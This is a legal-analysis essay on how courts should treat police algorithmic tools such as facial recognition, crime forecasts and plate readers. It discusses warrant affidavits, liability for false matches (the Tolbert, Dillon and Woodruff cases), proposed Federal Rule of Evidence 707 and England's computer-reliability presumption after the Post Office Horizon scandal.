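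Police would prefer courts to treat their tools as scientific instruments, like radar guns. An officer needn't understand the physics of radar if someone has calibrated the device and the officer used it properly. In *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, Goldberg argues that courts kept probable cause vague so that they could defer to officers' judgement in unusual situations. That reason disappears when a test result replaces the officer's observation. She argues that courts can and should quantify the reliability of dogs, facial recognition and DNA matching.

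A plate reader fits this model well, since anyone can compare its reading with the plate. A face match fits less well, because the software measures how similar two images are and a person chooses the score that counts as a match. Crime forecasts hardly fit at all. A radar gun's reading of 90 miles an hour is either right or wrong, but if software gives someone a 30% chance of committing a crime, no single outcome can prove it wrong. Only a large number of cases can show whether its forecasts are any good.

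### Is accuracy enough?

In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez imagines software that identifies suspicious apartments and is right 80% of the time. It uses more than 100 variables but displays only an address. He concedes that, read literally, the probable cause standard would seem to be satisfied. But he argues that explanations have always done more than reduce errors. They let a judge compare the suspicion with the best innocent account of the same facts, and check that the reasoning respects other constitutional values. In the past, police could rarely be accurate without an explanation, so courts didn't need to decide which of the two mattered. Brennan-Marquez would still allow police to cite a tool's output as part of their explanation, provided that a person can trace how the tool arrived at it.

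Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, considers a model that is right 80% of the time and predicts that a car contains drugs. She argues that accuracy is necessary but never sufficient, because the requirement of individual suspicion also protects dignity, autonomy and fair procedure. Autonomy is a concern because people can usually avoid suspicion by not behaving like criminals, but they can't avoid resembling a statistical category they know nothing about.

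Berman acknowledges that nobody has drawn a clear line between individual and general evidence, which is a difficulty for her position. In a standard puzzle, a reliable study shows that 60% of the rooms in a college dormitory contain drugs. Most lawyers feel that this can't justify searching any particular room. But an officer's claim that nervous drivers often carry drugs is also a generalisation, and it is vaguer than the study's finding.

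Jane Bambauer, another law professor whom *Plausible Cause* discusses, offers a numerical explanation of the puzzle. She would have courts consider the "hassle" rate, the chance that an innocent person gets stopped or searched. If police relied on the study to search the whole dormitory, they would be right 60% of the time but would search every innocent student. The hypothetical plate reader is right only 16% of the time, but it leads police to stop only one innocent driver in 1,000. A court that considered only success rates would approve the dormitory search more readily than the traffic stop.

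Supporters of a statistical test reply that police officers' hunches are opaque too, since an officer who acted on one can often find respectable reasons afterwards. Berman accepts that the present vague standard gives officials enormous discretion and that bias has long affected how they use it. A numerical test could limit that discretion, and some scholars want courts to examine success rates for this reason. This is a strong argument for testing officers as well as machines, but a weaker one for accepting a machine's output without an explanation, since poor scrutiny of officers doesn't make a model's reasoning any easier to check.

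Even someone who trusts statistics should accept that explanations also help judges avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a model flags a man as a likely drug dealer, and an officer adds that he has a drug conviction and often drives to a known drug market. If the model flagged him because of the conviction and the trips, the officer has only repeated evidence the model already used. A judge who doesn't know what went into the model can't tell whether the officer's evidence is independent, and so can't work out how much it adds.

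How much explanation a court needs should depend on the tool. It needs almost none for a plate reader, because the officer can check the output directly, but a great deal for a model that infers crime from lawful behaviour.

Forecasts of where crime will happen may deserve no weight in justifying a police stop. Ferguson predicted in 2012 that courts would treat such a forecast as a "plus factor", something that adds to other grounds for suspicion. Arcila (2014) suggests that society might be better off if courts excluded it, and a simple calculation supports Arcila's view. If one person in 10,000 on an ordinary street is about to commit a burglary, and software correctly identifies a street where the figure is three times as high, more than 99.9% of the people there still have no such plan. The forecast may be a good reason to send a patrol, but it gives police almost no reason to suspect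 any one person they meet there.

### A reliability inquiry for judges

Sinha proposes that courts assess a technology's reliability whenever they decide whether a search or seizure based on it was reasonable. The evidence and precedents above suggest what a judge would need to ask. Suppose police arrested a woman because software matched her custody photograph to an image from a doorbell camera.

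The judge would start by recognizing that the output means only that the two faces' similarity score passed a threshold somebody chose. Next, the judge would ask whether anyone independent had tested this version of the software, at this setting, on similar images. A test like the National Physical Laboratory's would be useful, but the judge should expect more errors on images from a doorbell camera.

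The judge would then need an estimate of how often such matches are right, which depends on both the error rates and how often the culprit is in the database. Police could make this estimate from their own records if they noted which earlier matches they had confirmed and which they had ruled out.

The judge would then set aside any evidence that depends on the match, such as a witness's choice of the same photograph. Records placing the woman's phone near the house that evening would be independent of the match. Finally, the judge would decide whether everything together amounted to probable cause, or to reasonable suspicion if the police had only stopped her briefly.

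An inquiry like this would be expensive. Many hearings would need an expert, and a public defender in a small county may not be able to pay for one. Officers can't do these calculations at the roadside, so police departments would have to do them in advance and turn them into simple instructions, such as reading the plate before every stop. Some guilty people would go free when judges excluded evidence. One court's approval of a tool could also become a precedent for others, even after an update had changed the software or police had lowered the minimum score.

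*Harris* is also a legal obstacle, because the Supreme Court objected that Florida's judges had turned a flexible standard into a rigid checklist. It might say the same of a fixed list of questions about software. Courts could avoid this by applying the presumption in *Harris* only to tools tested under the conditions in which police use them. The defence already has the right to challenge a dog's reliability, so extending that right to software would not require a new doctrine.

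Even a perfect inquiry would miss most mistaken stops, because they never lead to a prosecution. Sinha therefore recommends policy measures for those cases. Fraerman finds that police departments fail to screen technologies before relying on them, and calls for regulation outside the courts. Joh (2025) would treat the adoption of a new surveillance tool as an experiment on the communities where police use it. Police could then have reason to abandon a harmful tool even if it didn't clearly violate the Fourth Amendment. A properly run experiment would also record false alerts, which judges need in order to work out how often alerts are right.

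## What must police tell the judge about the machine, and who answers when it was wrong?

When police apply for a warrant, the suspect and the suspect's lawyer are absent, so the judge knows little beyond what the officer's sworn statement, or affidavit, contains. Unless someone tells the judge that a machine produced a match, the judge can't ask how reliable it is. Courts that later review the warrant presume that the affidavit is truthful and defer to the first judge's finding of probable cause, even if the affidavit omitted the match and that judge never had a chance to consider it.

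### False statements and omissions

A defendant can challenge the affidavit under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. According to *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio appeals court opinion by Calabrese (2025), the defendant must first make a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that probable cause depended on it. The judge then holds a hearing, where the defendant has to prove that the officer lied or was reckless. If the defendant succeeds, the judge sets the false statement aside and decides whether the rest of the affidavit establishes probable cause. If it doesn't, the warrant is void and prosecutors can't use what the search produced.

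Leaving something out counts as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about doing so. But "reckless" means the officer had serious doubts about the truth, and an officer who has never learned how often the software is wrong may have none. Officers will find it harder to claim they didn't know if the search results carry a printed warning.

An officer can also mislead a judge by making a result sound more certain than it was. In *Pinkney v. Meadville*, a witness told police that a man in a photograph looked "an awful lot like" the person who threw a punch in a bar. The officer wrote that the witness had "recognized" him, and a federal court in Pennsylvania held that this was misleading. Facial recognition software also reports only that one face looks like another, so an officer who describes its output as an identification makes the same mistake.

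Ohio has an additional rule, from *State v. Castagnola* (2015), about conclusions that an officer presents as facts. A suspect had said he looked up someone's address in court records. The detective assumed he had done this online with his computer, and got a warrant to search it without telling the judge that this was a guess. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the evidence. Under the rule, the more a hidden inference matters to probable cause, and the more complicated the reasoning behind it, the more important it is that the judge can test it. This applies strongly to face matches, which are more complicated than most inferences in an ordinary affidavit.

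### *State v. Tolbert*

In February 2024, a man shot another man twice in the back on a street in Cleveland, and the victim died at home. A camera recorded the shooting, but not clearly enough to identify the gunman. Six days later, detectives watching live cameras saw a man whose build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the gunman's. He left the area of a nearby apartment building and went to a shop. The detectives sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which searched for the face with Clearview AI's software. The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025).

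The results came with a warning that they were only leads and that investigators must verify them independently, but the centre called Tolbert a "likely match" in its email. The detective went further in the affidavit, telling the judge that police had "received an identification" through the centre and that the man was on parole at Apartment 1 in the building. The affidavit didn't mention facial recognition, the other people in the results or the warning.

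The judge signed the warrant. Police found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder.

In January 2025, the trial judge excluded the evidence, comparing the software to an anonymous informant. Prosecutors appealed, telling the court that the ruling had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge", according to The Record. An appeals court first refused to make the trial judge issue findings of fact, as Mealey's *Court Won’t Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025) reports. In September 2025, Calabrese and two colleagues reversed the ruling, without approving the affidavit, because the trial judge had not decided whether the detective's statements were knowingly or recklessly false, or whether the rest of the affidavit was enough.

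On 6 January 2026, the trial judge excluded the evidence again and this time made both findings against the police. Prosecutors appealed three days later. The appeal was still pending in June, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026).

Much of the second appeal is about the door the suspect used. Without the sentence about the identification, the affidavit shows that he went in and out of a three-storey building with several apartments, which doesn't normally justify searching one of them. Prosecutors reply that the front door he used leads only to Apartment 1. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Tolbert, points out that the affidavit didn't include this information. The detective explained it in a report dated the day after the judge signed the warrant.

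The outcome may also depend on how a court repairs a misleading affidavit. The trial judge removed the false statements. Under *Castagnola*, a court that finds only negligence instead adds the facts the officer left out and reconsiders the affidavit. A judge would then read that the software had returned several people, and that one of them was on parole in the building police were already watching. A random lookalike would be unlikely to live there, so the address corroborates the match, though Tolbert disputes that the state's records gave that address. The address would connect Tolbert to the man in the shop, but not directly to the shooting, because police linked that man to the gunman only by his appearance, clothing and walk.

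An honest affidavit might therefore have been enough. If the trial judge's ruling stands, the prosecution will have lost its main evidence because the affidavit left out information that would have taken only a few sentences to include.

### The "93% match"

A Florida suit concerns a warrant application that disclosed the software but allegedly exaggerated its result. The ACLU filed the suit for Robert Dillon in June 2026, as CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports. This account comes from Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested its allegations.

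In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen, and the sheriff's office ran a picture of about that quality through facial recognition. A sergeant reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features." The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, copied those words into the warrant application.

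The 93% is a similarity score, though a judge could easily take it to mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. A Florida police database that the sheriff's office can access held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one in a million photographs of the wrong person scores 93% or more against a given image. A search of that database would then return about 38 wrong photographs with scores of at least 93%.

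Dillon also alleges that O'Connell left out most of the evidence in his favor. The restaurant's manager had called the culprit a regular customer, which hardly fits someone who lived 300 miles away. Dillon had told O'Connell by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell had also requested plate-reader records for Dillon's two vehicles, and no reader in the county had recorded either one around the date of the crime. That is fairly weak evidence, since Dillon could have come in another car. But if the allegation is true, O'Connell told the judge about the machine output that implicated Dillon and withheld the plate-reader results.

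Police arrested Dillon at home in August 2024 and held him overnight. He pledged the title to his truck to pay for bail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charge.

### Good faith and database errors

Prosecutors can often use evidence from an unlawful search if the police acted in good faith. Courts exclude evidence mainly to discourage police misconduct, and the Supreme Court has reasoned that exclusion does little to discourage it when an officer made an honest and reasonable mistake. The exception doesn't apply when an officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge, so a defendant who wins under *Franks* has usually overcome it too.

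Two of the leading cases involve wrong computer records. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Phoenix police arrested a man at a traffic stop because their computer showed a warrant for him, and they found marijuana. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because court staff had apparently caused the error, and excluding the evidence would not have made the police more careful. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the police had kept the record. An Alabama officer arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had recalled five months before, and found drugs and a gun. The Court allowed this evidence too, by five votes to four, because the mistake resulted from isolated negligence. It said that courts could still exclude evidence for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and in some circumstances for "recurring or systemic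 negligence".

An officer who stops a car because nobody removed it from the list of stolen vehicles is in much the same position as the officer in *Herring*. A false face match is different because it can occur without a clerical error, when the software worked as configured. If a police force picks a minimum score at which a known share of searches will return an innocent person, those errors are a predictable result of its policy. They look more like systemic negligence than a clerk's mistake, at least if officers act on the results without checking them. In *Evans*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that police could not reasonably rely on a record system that "routinely leads to false arrests". But a defendant would have to prove that a tool does this, and will have little evidence if the police never count its false alerts.

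### Suing the officer

A person wrongly arrested can sue for damages, but qualified immunity protects an officer unless the officer violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. Under *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), an officer who obtained a warrant loses that protection if a reasonably competent officer would have known that the application fell short of probable cause. A judge's signature on the warrant makes that hard to show, even if the judge knew nothing about the software.

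Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit officer failed at an earlier point, because the judge held that she had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. After a carjacking in 2023, police ran an image of a woman from gas station video through facial recognition. The search produced 73 candidates, and an investigator picked Woodruff. The victim then chose her photograph from a set. Judge Judith Levy wrote that the arrest and Woodruff's time in jail were "troubling for many reasons", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*. She also accepted that the searches "may be fundamentally unreliable". But she ruled for the officer without a trial in August 2025, because the officer had not immediately known of anything that excluded Woodruff as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

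Both sides in the case agreed that the match alone could not supply probable cause, so the victim's choice from six photographs had to supply it. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff, argues that the set steered the victim towards the software's lookalike, because police had chosen the other five by hand and those were bound to look less like the culprit. The victim's choice is still some evidence, since the victim could have rejected all six. But according to Dillon's complaint, a witness had picked the innocent person from such a set in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests after false matches in the United States.

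In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, by contrast, the detective allegedly did nothing to confirm the match, and the judge refused him immunity at this stage, ID Tech reports. An officer in that position could have gained considerable protection by showing a witness six photographs. If courts accept any second piece of evidence, police can satisfy them with a witness identification, the kind of evidence a false match is most likely to produce.

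Immunity can also stop the law from developing. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), a judge may dismiss a suit because the right was not clearly established, without deciding whether the officer violated it. The next officer who does the same thing can then argue that the law is still unclear. For this reason, the ACLU asked Levy to decide probable cause first. She addressed it, though not in the way the ACLU wanted.

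### Suing the city

Cities don't have qualified immunity, but they are not automatically liable for what their officers do. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the plaintiff must show that a city's policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count, but *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) requires "deliberate indifference" to people's rights, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

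A wrongful-arrest suit against the police in Reno, Nevada, may depend on how officers were trained. The suit also involves police reliance on a private security system (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*). A department that accepts matches from outside companies may know even less about their error rates than about those of its own software, which makes training more important.

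Dillon makes a similar claim against Jacksonville Beach. The city's written policy calls matches "strictly investigative leads," but he alleges that it doesn't tell officers what to check before they ask for a warrant, or what to tell the judge. Known wrongful arrests elsewhere could help him show that the city had notice of the danger.

### Who pays for the machine's errors?

These doctrines can leave nobody responsible. In Cleveland, police told The Record that the decision to use facial recognition was the intelligence centre's, not theirs. The centre had passed on a lead with a warning supplied by Clearview, whose contract with the county includes a disclaimer that the product cannot be guaranteed, according to Hoodline. If a court finds that an officer reasonably trusted the tool, neither the officer nor the vendor has to compensate the person jailed by mistake.

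That gives both of them less reason to prevent the next one. It may even reward officers for not asking about the error rate, since an officer who never asks can truthfully claim to have had none of the doubts that make a later omission reckless. Dillon alleges that a sergeant left the usual warning out of an email. If so, the officer who received it is easier to defend.

The argument for protecting officers is still good. A patrol officer can't inspect the software and didn't choose the minimum score. If officers were liable for faults they couldn't see, some would ignore good leads, and others would be liable just for being unlucky. The rule for police bulletins protects officers in the same way.

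But this argument covers only hidden faults. An officer needs no technical knowledge to notice and check a list with several faces on it, a distance of 300 miles or a suspect's denial. The argument also doesn't justify protecting the department that bought the tool, chose its settings and could have tested it. It would be fairer to make the department pay for errors that an officer could not have noticed, but under *Monell* it often doesn't have to.

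Lawsuits can still change police practice. Detroit paid $300,000 to a man police wrongly accused of shoplifting after a false match. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a photo lineup that came from a facial recognition search. The new rules would have prohibited Woodruff's arrest, although the judge found that she had not shown it was unlawful.

### Rules that require more than a match

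*First Amended Complaint* lists at least 20 jurisdictions that ban police use of facial recognition, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont. It also lists Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana as states that restrict it. Under Maryland's 2024 law, a match may not be the sole basis for probable cause. Indiana, like Detroit, prohibits arrests based only on a match followed by a photo lineup. This rule is more useful than "leads only" because it specifies that such a lineup doesn't count as corroboration.

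Breaking such a rule doesn't necessarily violate the Constitution. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), police arrested a man for driving on a suspended licence when state law told them to issue a summons. The Supreme Court held that the arrest was constitutional because the police had probable cause, and it let prosecutors use the drugs the police found on him. A state that wants courts to exclude evidence after an uncorroborated match therefore has to say so in its own law. Even without that remedy, the rule can help a plaintiff show that the officer had been told not to rely on a match alone.

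These rules do little good if police keep the search secret. The ACLU cites a *Washington Post* investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Tolbert could challenge his warrant only because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the search. Requiring police to tell the judge when they apply for a warrant would cover even cases in which nobody is ever charged. Police would need to state in the affidavit that software produced the name, how many other people it returned, how good the image was, and what officers found when they checked.

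But many stops involve no warrant, and so no affidavit. If police stop a driver because of an alert and find nothing, there is no evidence to exclude and no prosecution in which to disclose the alert. The driver can sue, but may not know that a machine was involved. A court is also unlikely to order the police to stop using the tool. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man at a traffic stop. The Supreme Court refused to let him seek a ban on chokeholds because he could not show that police were likely to choke him again.

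Drivers whom the Border Patrol stops because of a "suspicious" travel pattern have even fewer options. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow a damages suit under the Constitution against a Border Patrol agent and made similar suits almost impossible. These drivers can still try to bring a claim against the federal government under a separate statute.

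## How should courts test machine output offered as evidence at trial?

If an automated alert leads police to a gun, prosecutors may never mention the alert at trial, because they can prove their case with the gun alone. They need the machine output when nothing else proves a point such as whose DNA was under a victim's fingernails or how much money was missing from a shop. The judge must then decide whether the output is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. If it is, the jurors decide how much weight to give it, if any.

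The Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply when a judge issues a warrant, so a face match can help justify an arrest even if it is too unreliable to put before a jury. At trial, judges often admit shaky evidence and leave the other side's lawyer to expose its weaknesses. That works fairly well with human witnesses, because the lawyer can question them.

### Cross-examination and its substitutes

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some machine output works like a witness's testimony, because the jury has to believe a claim on the machine's authority. A breath-test reading of 0.09% makes such a claim, unlike a bloodstained hammer. Human witnesses may lie, misremember, misperceive or speak unclearly, and cross-examination can expose these faults. Roth pointed out that machines have similar ones. A designer can build in a bias, a programmer can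 make a mistake, an operator can enter the wrong data, and the output can be ambiguous.

The rule against hearsay generally keeps out statements made outside court, but it doesn't screen out machine errors, because under the federal rules only a person can make a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), border agents arrested a man who said he had still been in Mexico. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a pin on the American side, at coordinates an agent had recorded. The Ninth Circuit held that the pin wasn't hearsay, because a program had placed it. The court said doubts about the program were a matter for authentication, but the defence had not objected on that ground.

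Lawyers can question whoever operated the machine, but the operator may know only how to use it, not how it works. Courts could instead give the other side some means of testing the machine itself.

The easiest test is to run the program again with the same input. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot but couldn't recall what he had asked it. The judge repeatedly asked Copilot the same question and got a different figure each time, according to papers collected for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules. The figures were all within about $3,000 of $950,000, so the test showed that Copilot was inconsistent but not that it was badly wrong, and identical answers wouldn't have proved it right.

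A court may learn more by comparing a program's output with that of a rival program. Before Nick Hillary's 2016 trial for the murder of a boy in Potsdam, New York, analysts used two programs to interpret a mixture of DNA from under the victim's fingernails. STRmix linked Hillary to the sample, while TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. The court couldn't tell from the disagreement which program was right, but it could see that the answer depended on the choice of software. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was later acquitted.

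Experts can also read the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. In *State v. Chun* (2008), experts reviewed the code in a breath-test device and found a fault that could produce a wrong result when a driver gave a third breath sample. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted the device as generally reliable but required a correction. Source code is less useful for a learned model, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set in training. A defence expert would learn more by running the model on cases with known answers.

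### Rule 702, *Daubert* and Rule 901(b)(9)

American law tests expert testimony much more strictly than machine output. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges assess a method's reliability by asking whether it is testable and has passed tests, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Some states still use an older test based only on general acceptance.

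The error rate is the most useful *Daubert* factor for software, provided that it came from tests that resembled the case at hand. Peer review counts for less when the developer wrote most of the studies. General acceptance could mislead a judge if it meant only that many police departments had bought the product.

Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), appeals courts defer heavily to a trial judge's decision on expert evidence and overturn it only for abuse of discretion. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same program, and an appeals court could uphold both.

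An expert who relies on software has to be able to defend it. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware, an expert used two commercial tools to value eight patents. He couldn't explain how one of them calculated its scores. He understood the other, but he weighted its inputs equally and didn't say why one of them, the number of inventors, would affect a patent's value. The judge excluded his testimony.

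If nobody calls an expert, the party offering the output may only have to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by describing it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The judge need only find enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept that showing. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person's written certificate can replace live testimony. An investigator's testimony that a program had always worked well might satisfy Rule 901(b)(9) but would probably fail Rule 702.

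Edward Imwinkelried, a professor of evidence law, has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal through federal opinions from 2020 to April 2026. Abolishing the rule wouldn't settle what should replace it.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee tried to close a gap in Rule 702 with a new Rule 707. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition result but only pressed the button and doesn't know how the system works. Rule 702 would apply to an expert who compared the faces, but it doesn't clearly apply to this witness.

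The draft text published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert if the same conclusion from a human witness would have had to meet them. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", a phrase it didn't define. A thermometer presumably qualifies, but a modern breath-test device might not, because it runs on complicated software that New Jersey's Supreme Court has had to consider.

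The Justice Department, the only member to vote against publishing Rule 707, argued that the rule was unnecessary. In a letter reproduced by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, it called the rule paradoxical because Rule 702 already covers output that needs an expert, and Rule 707 wouldn't apply to output that doesn't. The department also feared that judges would start demanding proof of reliability for toll records, file timestamps and the contents of phones. Every federal appeals court to consider the question has let prosecutors present data extracted with Cellebrite, a phone-copying tool, without expert testimony.

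The paradox depends on judges noticing when output needs an expert, which they may not do if a police officer presents it as plain fact. The department's better argument was that it knew of few or no real cases in which the existing rules had failed. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence offered without experts was already a problem, especially in criminal trials. Neither side can settle this by counting rulings, because there won't be a ruling if the defence lawyer doesn't realise that the output can be challenged.

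Public defenders mostly supported proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, although the Justice Department thought they had misunderstood it. Some supporters expected the rule to cover Cellebrite, while the department thought it would not change existing practice. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

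The department said that civil litigators overwhelmingly opposed the published version of the rule. Plaintiffs' lawyers had reason to worry about costs. The department warned that if the rule applied to hospital monitors, parties in injury and malpractice cases might have to prove each device reliable, even when its maker was not involved in the lawsuit. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

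Business groups, by contrast, feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts with machines. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, argued that it would encourage unreliable evidence. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She was right about the existing rules, but a lawyer might still read a new rule on machine evidence offered without an expert as permission to offer it.

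The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 to meet some of these objections. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the output, but allows other proof "in exceptional circumstances". According to the accompanying note, judges should usually exclude the output of a process that nobody can explain, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that validation found a low error rate.

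The expert who satisfies the judge before the trial need not appear in front of the jury. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ, a group of defence lawyers and corporations, asks whether jurors can meaningfully test such evidence with nobody to cross-examine. The committee considered a stricter version that required an expert at trial, but preferred the more flexible one. In its note, it suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume output is reliable just because a machine produced it. A warning seems a weak substitute for an expert at trial, since telling students in Skitka's flight simulator that they must verify a faulty aid made little difference to their errors.

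No version of the proposed rule is close to taking effect. Public comment closed on 16 February 2026, after two hearings and more than 70 written submissions. On 7 May the committee decided to study its redraft further instead of publishing it, and on 3–4 June its parent body, the Standing Committee, also declined to advance the rule, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in mid-May that any version was more than three years away.

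The committee met again in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look real. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an OpenAI lawyer on the panel doubted any scientific method would ever detect them. Yet only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a litigant challenge evidence as a deepfake. The meeting does not seem to have sped up work on the rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, partly because they can't agree how to define AI. Ontario has moved faster and expected to have the text of its own civil rules on AI-generated evidence in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

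### The English presumption and the Post Office

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required English prosecutors to show, before using a computer record, that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the record. This was less demanding than it sounds, since in *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the tills and the central computer behind them.

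The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded that section 69 served no useful purpose, and Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000. Criminal courts then applied an older presumption, developed for devices such as speedometers and traffic lights, that a machine had been working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it had not. If the defence did so, the prosecution had to prove the machine reliable.

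The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to make up any shortfall for which the Post Office held them responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 of them faced prosecution for offences such as theft and false accounting after Horizon showed money missing. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases itself.

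One defendant, Seema Misra, ran a branch in Surrey and stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She blamed Horizon. Her expert could suggest ways the system might have failed, but didn't have the records to show that it had failed at her branch. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

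In 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters sued, the High Court found that Horizon had contained numerous bugs and that some had caused false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors all along, and the Post Office had resisted disclosing it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

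The presumption wasn't the only cause. Prosecutors had a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and a prosecutor who hides evidence can abuse almost any rule. But the presumption made hiding evidence more effective, because defendants needed evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that its system was reliable, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence.

It also treated a national computer network like a speedometer. A broken speedometer tends to give wrong readings on most journeys, whereas a software fault may appear only in rare conditions, such as when a connection drops halfway through a transaction. Suppose 12,000 branches each produced monthly accounts and one set in 1,000 contained a false shortfall. Horizon would have been right 99.9% of the time and still have produced 144 false shortfalls a year, while prosecutions averaged fewer than 60 a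 year. A witness could truthfully tell a jury that the system worked well almost everywhere, but that would be weak evidence about a branch that prosecutors selected because its accounts didn't balance.

In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists suggested to the Ministry of Justice that the presumption be replaced. The party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the computer's known faults, error logs and records of changes. If these revealed a problem, that party would have to prove that the problem hadn't affected the evidence. In January 2025, the ministry asked for views on reforming the presumption in criminal cases, and suggested leaving out routine material such as text messages and photographs. A reform that covered every digital record would slow down ordinary trials, a difficulty similar to the one the American committee had with simple instruments.

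### Who has to prove it, and who has the evidence?

The American rules and the English presumption differ in what they require of the party offering machine evidence and the party challenging it. The table includes the American committee's draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which the committee has not approved.

| Rule | Who must show what |
|---|---|
| Rule 901(b)(9) | The party offering the output gives enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the process accurate |
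| Rule 702 and draft Rule 707 | The party offering the output shows that it is more likely than not reliable |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | The challenger gives enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, then the other party shows that the item is more likely than not genuine |
| Section 69 (England, until 2000) | The party offering the record shows that the computer worked properly or that any fault didn't matter |
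| The English presumption (from 2000) | The challenger produces evidence of a fault, then the other party proves that the computer worked |

Requiring the challenger to present evidence first is reasonable when both sides have access to the relevant facts. A person accused of sending a threatening voice message can say where they were and produce their own phone. But Misra couldn't examine Fujitsu's error log. When one side controls the machine's records, it can usually prove a fault, or rule one out, far more easily than the other side can.

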